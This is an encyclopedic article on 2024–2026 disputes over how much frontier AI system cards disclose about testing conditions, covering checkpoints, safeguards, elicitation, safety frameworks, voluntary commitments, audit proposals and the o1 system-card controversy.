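# Disputes over what frontier AI system cards disclose about testing conditions, 2024 to 2026

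## System cards, testing conditions and the promises behind them

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a new model or product. It describes what the system can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, what safeguards it has and, in recent years, why the developer judged it fit to release. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually publish one at or near launch. Some use another name, such as model card or model report.

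Developers do most of the testing. Outsiders can rarely repeat it, so they depend on the system card for the facts they need to interpret a result. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers, journalists, watchdog groups and legislators argued with developers about how much of this information the cards disclosed and how soon developers published them.

### From model card to system card

The format descends from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a record of one or two pages. They were concerned about software such as face recognition, which worked worse for some groups of people than for others, a fault discovered only after the software was in use. The proposed card had nine parts, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations.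 The paper included two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic-comment detector.

Both sides of the later dispute can find support in that paper. Mitchell and her coauthors pointed to the electronics industry's datasheets, which report how a component performs under different test conditions. They included a line on their card for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones. They also wrote that companies did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques to complete the card.

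OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in 2023 helped to set the pattern for the longer documents of today, according to Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models, from 2025, ran to 124 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, runs to more than 200. It covers two configurations of one model. Fable, the public one, has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, for vetted users, relaxes some of them. Anthropic reports tests in seven areas:

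- catastrophic risk, under the company's own safety policy
- cyberattack and cyberdefense
- responses to harmful requests
- safety when the model acts as an agent, using tools on its own
- alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends
- the welfare of the model itself
- general capabilities, such as coding and science

Other developers arrange the material differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page with a change log, which gained six entries in the four weeks after publication. In one, OpenAI revised its scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Google keeps its model cards short. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes such cards as a source of "essential information" that the company may update as it revises the model. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind presented its fuller argument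 about severe risk in a separate report under its safety framework, and Samadi found that a reader also needed a third document, on methods, to follow the company's case.

### What a test result depends on

Suppose a system card includes the sentence "the model solved 40% of the tasks", where the tasks are 100 exercises in breaking into computer systems. This result means little without the testing conditions: the model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, number of attempts, scoring method and test date.

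The first question is which version of the model was tested. Developers save a model many times during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Later checkpoints can behave differently, so if the 40% comes from a checkpoint saved a month before release, the released model might score 30% or 60%. Different versions can also share a name. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a March version and a May version, and Google DeepMind had to change the names in its model card to tell them apart. Anthropic states in the September 2026 card that results come from the final snapshots, its word for checkpoints, unless a passage specifies otherwise.

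Safeguards can move the figure even further. Suppose the model refused 50 of the 100 exercises because it had been trained to refuse such requests, and solved 40 of the 50 it attempted. The score is still 40%, but an attacker who got round the refusals might succeed closer to 80% of the time, if the refused exercises were no harder than the rest. Developers therefore often measure dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. A score of 40% from that version is a fair guide to the underlying ability and probably overstates what an ordinary customer could get. Some tests of safeguards leave part of them out. When OpenAI measured how well GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), it switched off the classifiers that protect the public product, and noted that the results therefore cover only one layer of protection.

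Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. A model with no tools can only write out a plan of attack. With a terminal and a scaffold (software that lets the model run a command, read the error and try again), the same model may complete exercises it would otherwise fail. How long the model may reason before answering also affects results. Developers sometimes misreport such settings. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

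The number of attempts is the testing condition whose effect is easiest to show with arithmetic. A model reported to have "solved" 40% of tasks may have had a single try at each, or it may have solved them at least once in ten tries, a measure researchers call pass@10. In the second case, its single-try success rate could be far lower. If the tasks are equally hard and the tries independent, a model with a chance *p* of success on one try has a 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ chance of at least one success in ten, which is 40% when *p* is about 5%. Under the same assumptions, a model that succeeds 40% of the time on one try would succeed at least once in ten more than 99% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap between the two measures is usually smaller. Still, an attacker who can check whether a break-in worked may need only one success.

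### Safety frameworks and threshold determinations

These details matter most when a developer bases a decision on a result. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each level requires. A threshold determination is the developer's decision about whether a model reaches one of those levels.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that accelerates AI research. If a model reaches the High level in any of these areas, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it, and if it reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have them during development. Staff compile the test results into an internal report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the report and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.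 Test scores alone don't determine whether a model has reached a level, because the group also applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a first for the company.

OpenAI's framework is also fairly specific about testing conditions. The company intends to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. It still treats the result as a lower bound. For major releases, it promises to publish the scope of testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasoning, though it may redact or summarize them to protect safety or intellectual property.

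Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company assesses a new frontier model against them before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is capable enough to undermine the earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable. The framework's section on disclosure covers disclosure to governments and, at the company's discretion, other outside organizations, but does not promise a public report on each model.

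Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework. The February 2026 revision added Risk Reports, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, go beyond the system cards to assess overall risk. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, in addition to a system card for each model release. In a typical determination, from the September 2026 card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon (its CB-1 level), but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one (its CB-2 level). Anthropic said it held this view "with some uncertainty".

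### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

Critics who accuse a developer of withholding a report usually cite two sets of voluntary promises. Seven companies made the first in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the sixth of eight commitments is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include:

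- the safety tests that the company ran, including tests for dangerous abilities so far as it is "responsible to publicly disclose" them
- serious weaknesses that affect which uses the model is suited to
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of its fitness for deployment

The scope clause limits all this to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

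The second set came out of an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on May 21, 2024 with sixteen signatories, and later added more. In the copy archived by AGORA (2024), the companies affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable and unsuitable uses. They also promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether a model has crossed them.

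The companies agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these steps, except where disclosure would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they hold back with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers who should receive what. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk.

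### What the promises leave open

Neither text sets a deadline for reporting on a particular model. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, the newsletter Transformer wrote that the company had broken its promises to the US government. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported the same charge and Google's reply that a report was "forthcoming". Under the sixth commitment alone, Google could answer that a late report still meets its obligation. The preamble gives the critics a stronger case, because there the White House described a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and counted publishing the test results as part of that duty. But the preamble is a statement of principle, not part of the numbered list of actions the companies agreed to take.

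The required level of detail is just as uncertain. The White House list names subjects for a report to cover, and a paragraph on each would arguably satisfy it. The list does not cover the checkpoint, the tools or the number of attempts. Because the commitments were vague, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to score compliance. Seven of these were for public reporting. They then searched for company documents published by the end of 2024. The average score across sixteen companies was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. A low score on security, for example, may only mean that a company kept its practices private, as it was entitled to do. This does not apply to public reporting, where the promise was to publish, but a company could still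 earn all seven of those points without disclosing how it ran any of its tests.

The hardest question may be what counts as a new model. Read strictly, the July 2023 scope clause covers only a model more powerful than every other on the market, so a developer whose new model was second best would not have to publish a report. Wang and colleagues note that the eight companies that joined in September 2023 got a different clause, which covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI more broadly still, to include models that only match the most advanced ones. None of these definitions specifies whether a company must report again when it updates or fine-tunes a model it has already reported on.

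Developers have set their own rules for which models need a safety report. OpenAI issued none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported, while Google planned to publish its fuller reports "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they come from. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their abilities stem mainly from the same original training run, though the company promises further testing of new versions where its rules call for it.

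The White House commitments had no monitoring mechanism, which Wang and colleagues regard as a key design flaw. The signatories meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice have since set formal rules for some of those issues.

### The disputes by date

| Date | Developer and system | Point at issue |
|---|---|---|
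| December 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | Tests on a near-final version of the model |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, deep research | System card published weeks after launch |
| March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No model card at launch |
| April 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Little detail in the card once published |
| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 | Version entered on a public leaderboard |
| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 | Length and detail of the model card |
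| April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | No safety report for a model "not a frontier model" |
| 2026 | Developers subject to SB 53 | First complaints under the California law |

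## The case for disclosing testing conditions in full

Critics want fuller system cards for different reasons. Journalists and watchdog groups mostly argue that companies promised public reports and should publish them on time. Researchers who study evaluation argue that nobody can interpret a score without knowing how the developer obtained it. Advocates of auditing add that even a complete report is the developer's own account, which outsiders need some way to check. A developer could satisfy any one of these groups without satisfying the other two.

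### Promises

The argument that companies should disclose what they promised to disclose doesn't depend on any view about how dangerous a model is. Transformer made this argument in March 2025 about the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scope clause in the White House commitments might have exempted the model, but Google had announced it as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", and Transformer concluded from this that the promise applied.

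The newsletter also objected that, without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had even tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to help people build biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to having that ability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro might pose the same danger if it was better than those models. Transformer argued that publication is the only way to hold companies to good practice when they regulate themselves. On this view, the date of a report matters as much as its content, because people are already using the model before the report appears, and answering questions in private doesn't help much. OpenAI had given the newsletter some information about its safety tests of deep research on request, but Transformer still faulted it for launching the product without a card.

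The watchdog group The Midas Project and members of the UK Parliament have also accused developers of breaking their pledges. Some of those pledges are in the companies' own policies, such as Anthropic's pledge to "publicly release key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", excluding sensitive details. Like the White House list, this wording lets the company decide how much detail to give, so a developer that publishes a card with little detail on launch day has arguably kept its pledge.

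### Measurement

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often write system cards in the style of scientific papers but leave out basic facts about method that a scientific reader would need. Without those facts, a reader can't tell whether a low score on a test of dangerous abilities reflects a weak model, a weak effort to draw the ability out, or active safeguards. A claim that a model scored "above human average" is also hard to use if the developer doesn't specify which humans took the test.

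Incomplete disclosure also makes test results harder to compare. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers can follow them only if the developer documents them well.

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, revised after comments from 23 experts, some of them at frontier AI companies. To meet it in full, a developer has to identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods of elicitation (the effort to bring out the model's full ability) and the number of runs, and explain what result would have changed its conclusion. In one of the worked examples, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level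 of a science undergraduate, on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score would be minor evidence that the model has it, and would call for more testing. A reader who later sees a score of 55% knows how the developer interprets it, and that the developer chose this interpretation before the test.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that this kind of detail protects against too much caution as well as too little, since governments and outside experts need the same evidence to reject a false alarm. They also tried to limit the work of reporting, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), however, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found no full account of elicitation in any of three leading reports from spring 2025.

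In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) considered who ran a test and on what terms, as well as the test itself. From 25 earlier papers, they identified six kinds of context that a reader needs. They then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and early 2025. For each kind of context, they gave a report 2 points for thorough coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none.

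| Kind of context | What evaluators should report | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The version and parts tested, the threat in question, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The set-up, why the test measures the ability, and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | How deeply they could inspect the system, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
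| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can send corrections | 1.10 |

Staufer and colleagues also scored the reports on three general principles. The reports scored higher for admitting limitations (1.30) and justifying choices (1.10) than for stating assumptions (0.56). The average over all nine items was 0.86.

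Evaluators described their tests much better than the circumstances around them. Only seven of the 20 reports covered access and resources at all, and none scored more than 1 point for it. Three reports covered integrity, but they mostly described the contracts of people hired to provide a human comparison, not those of the evaluators. No report stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further fine-tuning of the model.

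Company secrecy can't explain all the gaps. Four Google DeepMind documents in the sample scored between 0.56 and 1.44, the highest score of all. An evaluation developer at an AI company, one of ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed, said that people ran out of time or thought the technical details were proof enough of quality. Outside rules gave them little reason to do more, since only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources.

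The study has limits as evidence about system cards. Its sample mixes them with research papers and outside evaluators' reports, and its three-point scale leaves out a lot of detail. The scores measure only disclosure, so evaluators who admitted that nobody had reviewed their work and explained why would have received full marks for review. The sample also ends in February 2025, before Anthropic's cards exceeded a hundred pages.

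More recent figures suggest that the problem has persisted even as cards have grown longer. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked for the basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer and the "temperature", which controls how random its output is. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers disclosed none.

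These results come mostly from general benchmarks, and the researchers mostly collected them automatically from leaderboards and databases. If a developer disclosed a setting in a card but the database omitted it, the setting would presumably count as missing. The 96.5% is therefore better evidence about the public record as a whole than about any one company's card. But missing settings still matter. Among 181 groups of results where several organizations had reported the same metric, Reuel and colleagues found 94 in which the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a gap comes from how the tests were run or from a mistake.

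### The word "system"

Even a well-documented test may not cover everything customers receive. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who now promotes independent auditing, raised this point in June 2025, when OpenAI released o3-pro without a new system card. The product lets the o3 model spend far more computing power on each question. Brundage objected that developers use the term "system card" because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". A card that covers only the model leaves out the computing time, tools and filters that come with it.

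He suspected that o3-pro belonged at the same risk level as o3, and he could accept that OpenAI had skipped a full assessment, perhaps because the results would hardly have differed. In that case, he thought, the company "should just say that". He worried about the habit of following careless procedures, which would become more dangerous as the systems improved.

In *o3 turns pro*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2025) agreed that OpenAI could release o3-pro without a new system card if it explained why. An acceptable explanation would be that it had tested o3 with more compute from the start, or had tested o3-pro and found no difference that mattered. He rejected the possible excuse that a product for subscribers paying $200 a month didn't count as a release. He also wanted to see o3-pro's scores on the charts, since they had presumably changed.

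Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) later generalized the point in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warning against "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. A developer may run many versions at once, and the public product may be the best behaved of them. The developer may also change a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm inside software that chains many steps together. Good controls can also keep the risk from a worrying model low, so correcting these errors doesn't always make a system look more dangerous than its card suggests.

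### Verification

Even if a developer answered every question on both checklists, readers would still have to trust the answers. Staufer and colleagues concede this but hope that explicit disclosure will be a first step towards formal scrutiny. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning of what companies may do with safety evidence. But a reporting checklist could hardly have stopped Volkswagen, because the company could have entered the same false figures.

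Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust. Developers can publish only some of the details because they have legitimate reasons to keep many of them confidential. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt a company that evaluates its own systems while competing to release products quickly, and they can rarely tell from public documents whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues also predict that non-public information will become more important, partly because developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally.

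The proposed answer is an independent audit with secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** usually takes a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors query several versions of the model and can switch some safeguards off. They would notice glaring gaps, but they take most of the company's statements at face value and could miss abilities that need skilled elicitation.
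- **Level 2** takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and interview staff. They could catch a company that published only its favorable results, though probably not one that set out to deceive them.
- **Levels 3 and 4** involve continuous access to the whole company and aim to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026 the paper described Level 3 as very difficult at best and Level 4 as infeasible.

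Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors missed catastrophic problems, and warn about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors also depend on developers' goodwill for access. An audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the system, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid. Staufer and colleagues had looked for such expiry conditions in 20 reports and found none.

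### What would be enough

Transformer would accept a public report at launch that covers the safety tests and their results. It doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises, so it wants governments to regulate them.

McCaslin and colleagues would accept a single document that meets every applicable criterion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report. They insist that a perfect score wouldn't show that the model is safe, or even that the tests were good. Staufer and colleagues ask for a broader set of facts but would accept them in a section of an ordinary system card.

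Reuel and colleagues doubt that another checklist will help, because people have to fill in checklists by hand, which duplicates work, and developers haven't widely adopted such documents in the past. The researchers instead built software that collects what developers and others have already published and displays the gaps, without grading anyone. The software can't recover a setting that nobody disclosed.

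Brundage and colleagues argue that a Level 1 audit should be the minimum for frontier AI and that the most advanced companies should soon reach Level 2. They still want developers to publish more than they do now.

The camps share members. Chris Painter and Rishi Bommasani co-authored both STREAM and *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper co-authored both *Audit Cards* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, although the auditing paper notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim. Much of the disagreement is about how far to go, and auditors can check a company's claims more easily if the company has written them down precisely.

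The remedies do compete for time. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes effort from evaluators who have little to spare, and a Level 2 audit takes months. A company that must publish on launch day will find a short card easier to produce than a complete one, and to have a Level 2 audit ready by then, it would have to start long before the launch or delay it.

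## The case for shorter, later or proxy reporting

Some of the developers' answers to these demands come from staff who work on safety. Rohin Shah, who heads the Google DeepMind team working on the safety of future, more general AI, gave several in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. The interview came out in June 2026, but part of it was recorded before Anthropic revised its policy in February. Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google. He thinks the main purpose of a safety report is to record the company's formal judgment that a model is safe to release. He considers it less important for the report to let outsiders check the work, because research papers can explain the methods and auditors with access to the company can test the judgment.

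If he is right, a short card can be adequate. But each of the usual reasons for omitting information applies only to certain kinds of information.

### Details that could help an attacker

A full account of a dangerous-capability test might teach someone how to do harm, or give them the idea. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the contents of a biological safety test by who should see them.

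| Who should see it | Information about the test |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, type of test, model tested, sample task, method of analysis, main results, limitations |
| Trusted experts, other developers and governments | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and interpretation, ways of enhancing the model's abilities |
| The developer and others directly responsible for the risk | Specific exploitable weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

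These are defaults, and the Forum would let an item move to a more private tier if results were alarming. But hazard does not justify leaving out most testing conditions. Knowing that testers used the checkpoint saved on March 3, for example, would not help an attacker build a weapon, and neither would knowing the test date, the number of runs or the margin of error.

Elicitation is a harder case because if testers find a scaffold or fine-tuning recipe that makes a model much better at biology, an attacker could use it too. The Forum put such details in the middle tier but noted that many experts wanted them public. It suggested that developers might publish the hours spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools, and withhold the recipe. Some experts also wanted developers to disclose more of everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In that case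 there should be less to hide, and outsiders have more need to check the claim.

When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM accepts a statement from an independent body that has seen them. The developer keeps its credit only if the card also confirms that the developer gave that body the specific information withheld from the card. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of elicitation so sensitive that only an outsider who has seen the details can vouch for its rigor. Developers can do the same with anything they reasonably believe the public is better off not knowing. Reed and colleagues followed this rule when they graded three model reports from spring 2025, so a developer couldn't earn credit just by citing security.

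Developers can often redact part of a detail and publish the rest. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer removes the pathogen, the genetic target and about 600 words of laboratory protocol from a sample question and answer. The reader can still see what kind of task it was and that the question was at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

Shah objected to any blanket promise to give outside evaluators access to secrets because many of them have weaker information security than Google, which is a reasonable worry. But he also said that the US and British government AI safety institutes have partnerships with almost all the frontier companies, so a developer that wants an attestation can usually share its secrets with one of them.

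### Test questions that leak into training data

AI models learn from text, much of it from the web. If a developer publishes its test questions and answers, a later model may train on them and score well from memory. The test then no longer measures the model's ability, and the developer has to pay experts to write another.

This is a good reason to keep most of a test private, but Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single sample question would preserve much of the benefit of secrecy. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning. If Anthropic had published one question and a later model memorized it, that model's score would rise by about three percentage points at most, assuming every question counted equally,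 and Anthropic could drop the question from future tests. The Forum also recommends publishing one sample question per benchmark, redacted if necessary, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included one.

Leakage is a danger only for questions and answers, so it is no reason to withhold the number of questions, the qualifications of the people who wrote them, the scores of human experts or the version of the model that took the test.

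### Results from a close relative

Developers also argue that they needn't repeat every test on every version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two ways to clear a model by comparison. The new model may be less capable than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards, or it may be about as capable as a model that safeguards have made safe, provided it gets similar safeguards. Such comparisons rely mostly on automated tests and take days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) similarly treats most of its results as "strong proxies" for the Pro setting, with separate tests where OpenAI thinks the setting could change the risk.

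Shah defends using earlier results with an argument about safety margins. Suppose a model would become dangerous at a score of 80% on some test, and the developer sets its alarm at 60%. If a checkpoint scores 55%, the version released a month later would have to score 25 points higher to reach the danger level. Shah thinks AI abilities grow smoothly enough with computing power and labor for a developer to put a rough upper limit on the gain between test and release. He said Google DeepMind had worked this way since the first version of its safety framework.

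The argument is sound if the margin is wide and the estimate of *g* is good. The Forum concedes that automated methods for checking that a later version hasn't changed too much are "not yet reliable", and that small benchmark gains can matter more as a model nears a threshold. It adds that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower on the old tests. Shah limits the argument to abilities. A model's inclination to do harm can change a lot with small changes late in training, so he thinks developers need to check it before release when their safety case depends on it.

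None of this justifies hiding which version the developer tested. A developer that tested the final model can set *g* at zero. One that relies on an earlier checkpoint is asking readers to accept an estimate of *g*, which they can't judge without knowing which checkpoint it was and what changed afterwards. STREAM allows stand-ins if the developer states whether the tested version is identical to the released one and, when it tested only stand-ins, estimates the difference in ability, even if only with a brief description in words. Readers can't safely guess the difference themselves, because even its direction can be surprising. On two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without.

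### Tests that only have to rule out danger

A company advertising a model wants the highest score it can get, but a safety tester may only need to know whether the model falls below some threshold. In the Forum's virology example, developers may use human expert performance as that threshold. If novices working with the model do far worse than experts on the key laboratory tasks, the developer can conclude that lack of skill is still a barrier for novices. The Forum notes that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level.

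When a model is clearly above the threshold for safeguards, its exact score matters little to the decision, because the developer has to apply them anyway. But weak testing can lead a developer to conclude wrongly that a model falls below the threshold. In a table of invented results, McCaslin and colleagues give one model an average of 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with a better scaffold, more resources and the best of five answers. A developer with a 60% threshold would clear the model on the first score but not on the second.

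Testers don't have to find the model's best possible score, but they do have to get close to what a determined attacker could achieve. The Forum accepts this and advises developers to match the resources of realistic attackers, allow for techniques discovered after release and consider putting a time limit on the result. So a developer can leave out settings that no plausible attacker would use, but it should reasonably be expected to report the threshold, the reason for choosing it and how hard the testers tried. The conclusion that the model falls below the threshold depends on all three.

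If danger is judged against expert performance, readers also need the experts' scores. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other studies and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model. Even allowing for that, these scores would be weak grounds for ruling out danger by that standard.

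Google DeepMind relied heavily on a second cybersecurity test to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's critical level, but published no scores from it. Shah said the test was still under construction, and that if the company had published scores, the next report would have needed a section on why the old and new results weren't comparable. Wiblin, who was interviewing him, said a cynic might find it "awfully convenient" for a test to be good enough to clear a model but not good enough to describe. Shah replied that satisfying such a critic would take at least the detail of an academic paper, and that a reader learns very little from a bare score of 10 out of 12.

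He has a point about bare scores, but a developer can publish a provisional figure with a warning. OpenAI did so for a health benchmark in the GPT-5.5 card. It had changed how it ran the test, so it recalculated older models' scores and warned that the new scores might differ from those in earlier cards.

### Too little time before launch

Companies want to release a model as soon as it is ready, but the Forum estimates that a closer look at a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. Shah argues that requiring all tests before launch pushes developers towards quick tests even when slower ones would be more informative. He also says that a new test is good enough to inform a decision long before it is stable and well enough documented to publish.

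This is a good argument for publishing the full method of a new test later, and for lighter testing of small upgrades, but it doesn't apply to facts the testers already have. By the time a company decides to launch, its staff know which version they tested, with which tools and safeguards, how many tries it had and what it scored. They could copy some of the other missing items, such as the number of questions in a public benchmark, from the original paper. STREAM's criteria also include disclosing how long the safety team had to consider the results before launch, which a company short of time could do in a sentence.

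Shah doubts that many readers want the details. Policy specialists have told him they valued the explanations of method in Google DeepMind's reports, but when he asked about the papers that explain the methods in full, most had never heard of them. He concluded that the details can't matter much to these specialists. Another explanation is that people read what a company publishes on launch day and miss what it publishes elsewhere, which would be a reason to put the essential facts in the card.

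### Is candor punished?

Companies that publish more give critics more to find, and if only disclosure draws criticism, a sensible company will publish less. Shah makes a related complaint, that outsiders reward companies for looking good. He recalled that critics called Google's first safety framework weak partly because it never used the word "commit", though he thought it was an honest guide to what Google would do. He also warned that a company could boast of 1,000 hours of testing and ignore everything it found. This is a problem for the Forum's idea of publishing testing hours in place of methods.

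The study by Reed and colleagues shows how the effect can arise without any ill will. They picked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because those companies' reports were among the most detailed available, and published a chart of the gaps in them. Some other companies don't appear in the chart because they had no report on their flagship models, or one with too little detail to compare. One criticism was possible only because OpenAI had disclosed that it gave o3 a virology test in a format with one correct answer per question, and that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later used a harder format and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. The makers published their recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out.

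Wiblin put to Shah the opposing view that a company's reporting on today's models is outsiders' best evidence of how it will behave when models are more dangerous. Shah would rather people judged companies on work that matters for safety, such as testing for misuse, reporting to governments and preparing for future risks. But outsiders learn about that work mostly from the companies' own reports.

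Unfair criticism may explain why a company stops publishing details, but it doesn't make any particular detail unsafe or impractical to publish. Fixing this is mostly up to the critics. STREAM's scoring gives half a point for an incomplete but useful answer and nothing for no answer, so a company that publishes no report would come last if the graders include it in the chart.

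## Was the tested model the released model?

On December 5, 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It replaced a trial version, o1-preview, but often scored lower than the preview in the system card, which puzzled readers. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too far, or cut its thinking time to make it more usable.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave a different explanation, saying that OpenAI had run some of the tests, including those for dangerous abilities, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon wrote that the released model was "better than the preview in every meaningful way" and wasn't sure why the company "did not communicate this better".

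This exchange led Mowshowitz to conclude, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that much of the card described a different model from the one on sale. He had already drafted a review that took the scores at face value, and had to rewrite it. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which results came from the released model. Two days later he still had no substantive reply.

Mowshowitz was more concerned about the risk ratings than the benchmark scores. OpenAI had rated o1 medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. He assumed that OpenAI would give the released model the same ratings, but he had no way to know. He wouldn't have been surprised if it belonged at medium in more areas, but a high rating would have surprised him. He worried more that the same mistakes could one day lead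 OpenAI to rate a model medium risk when it was actually high.

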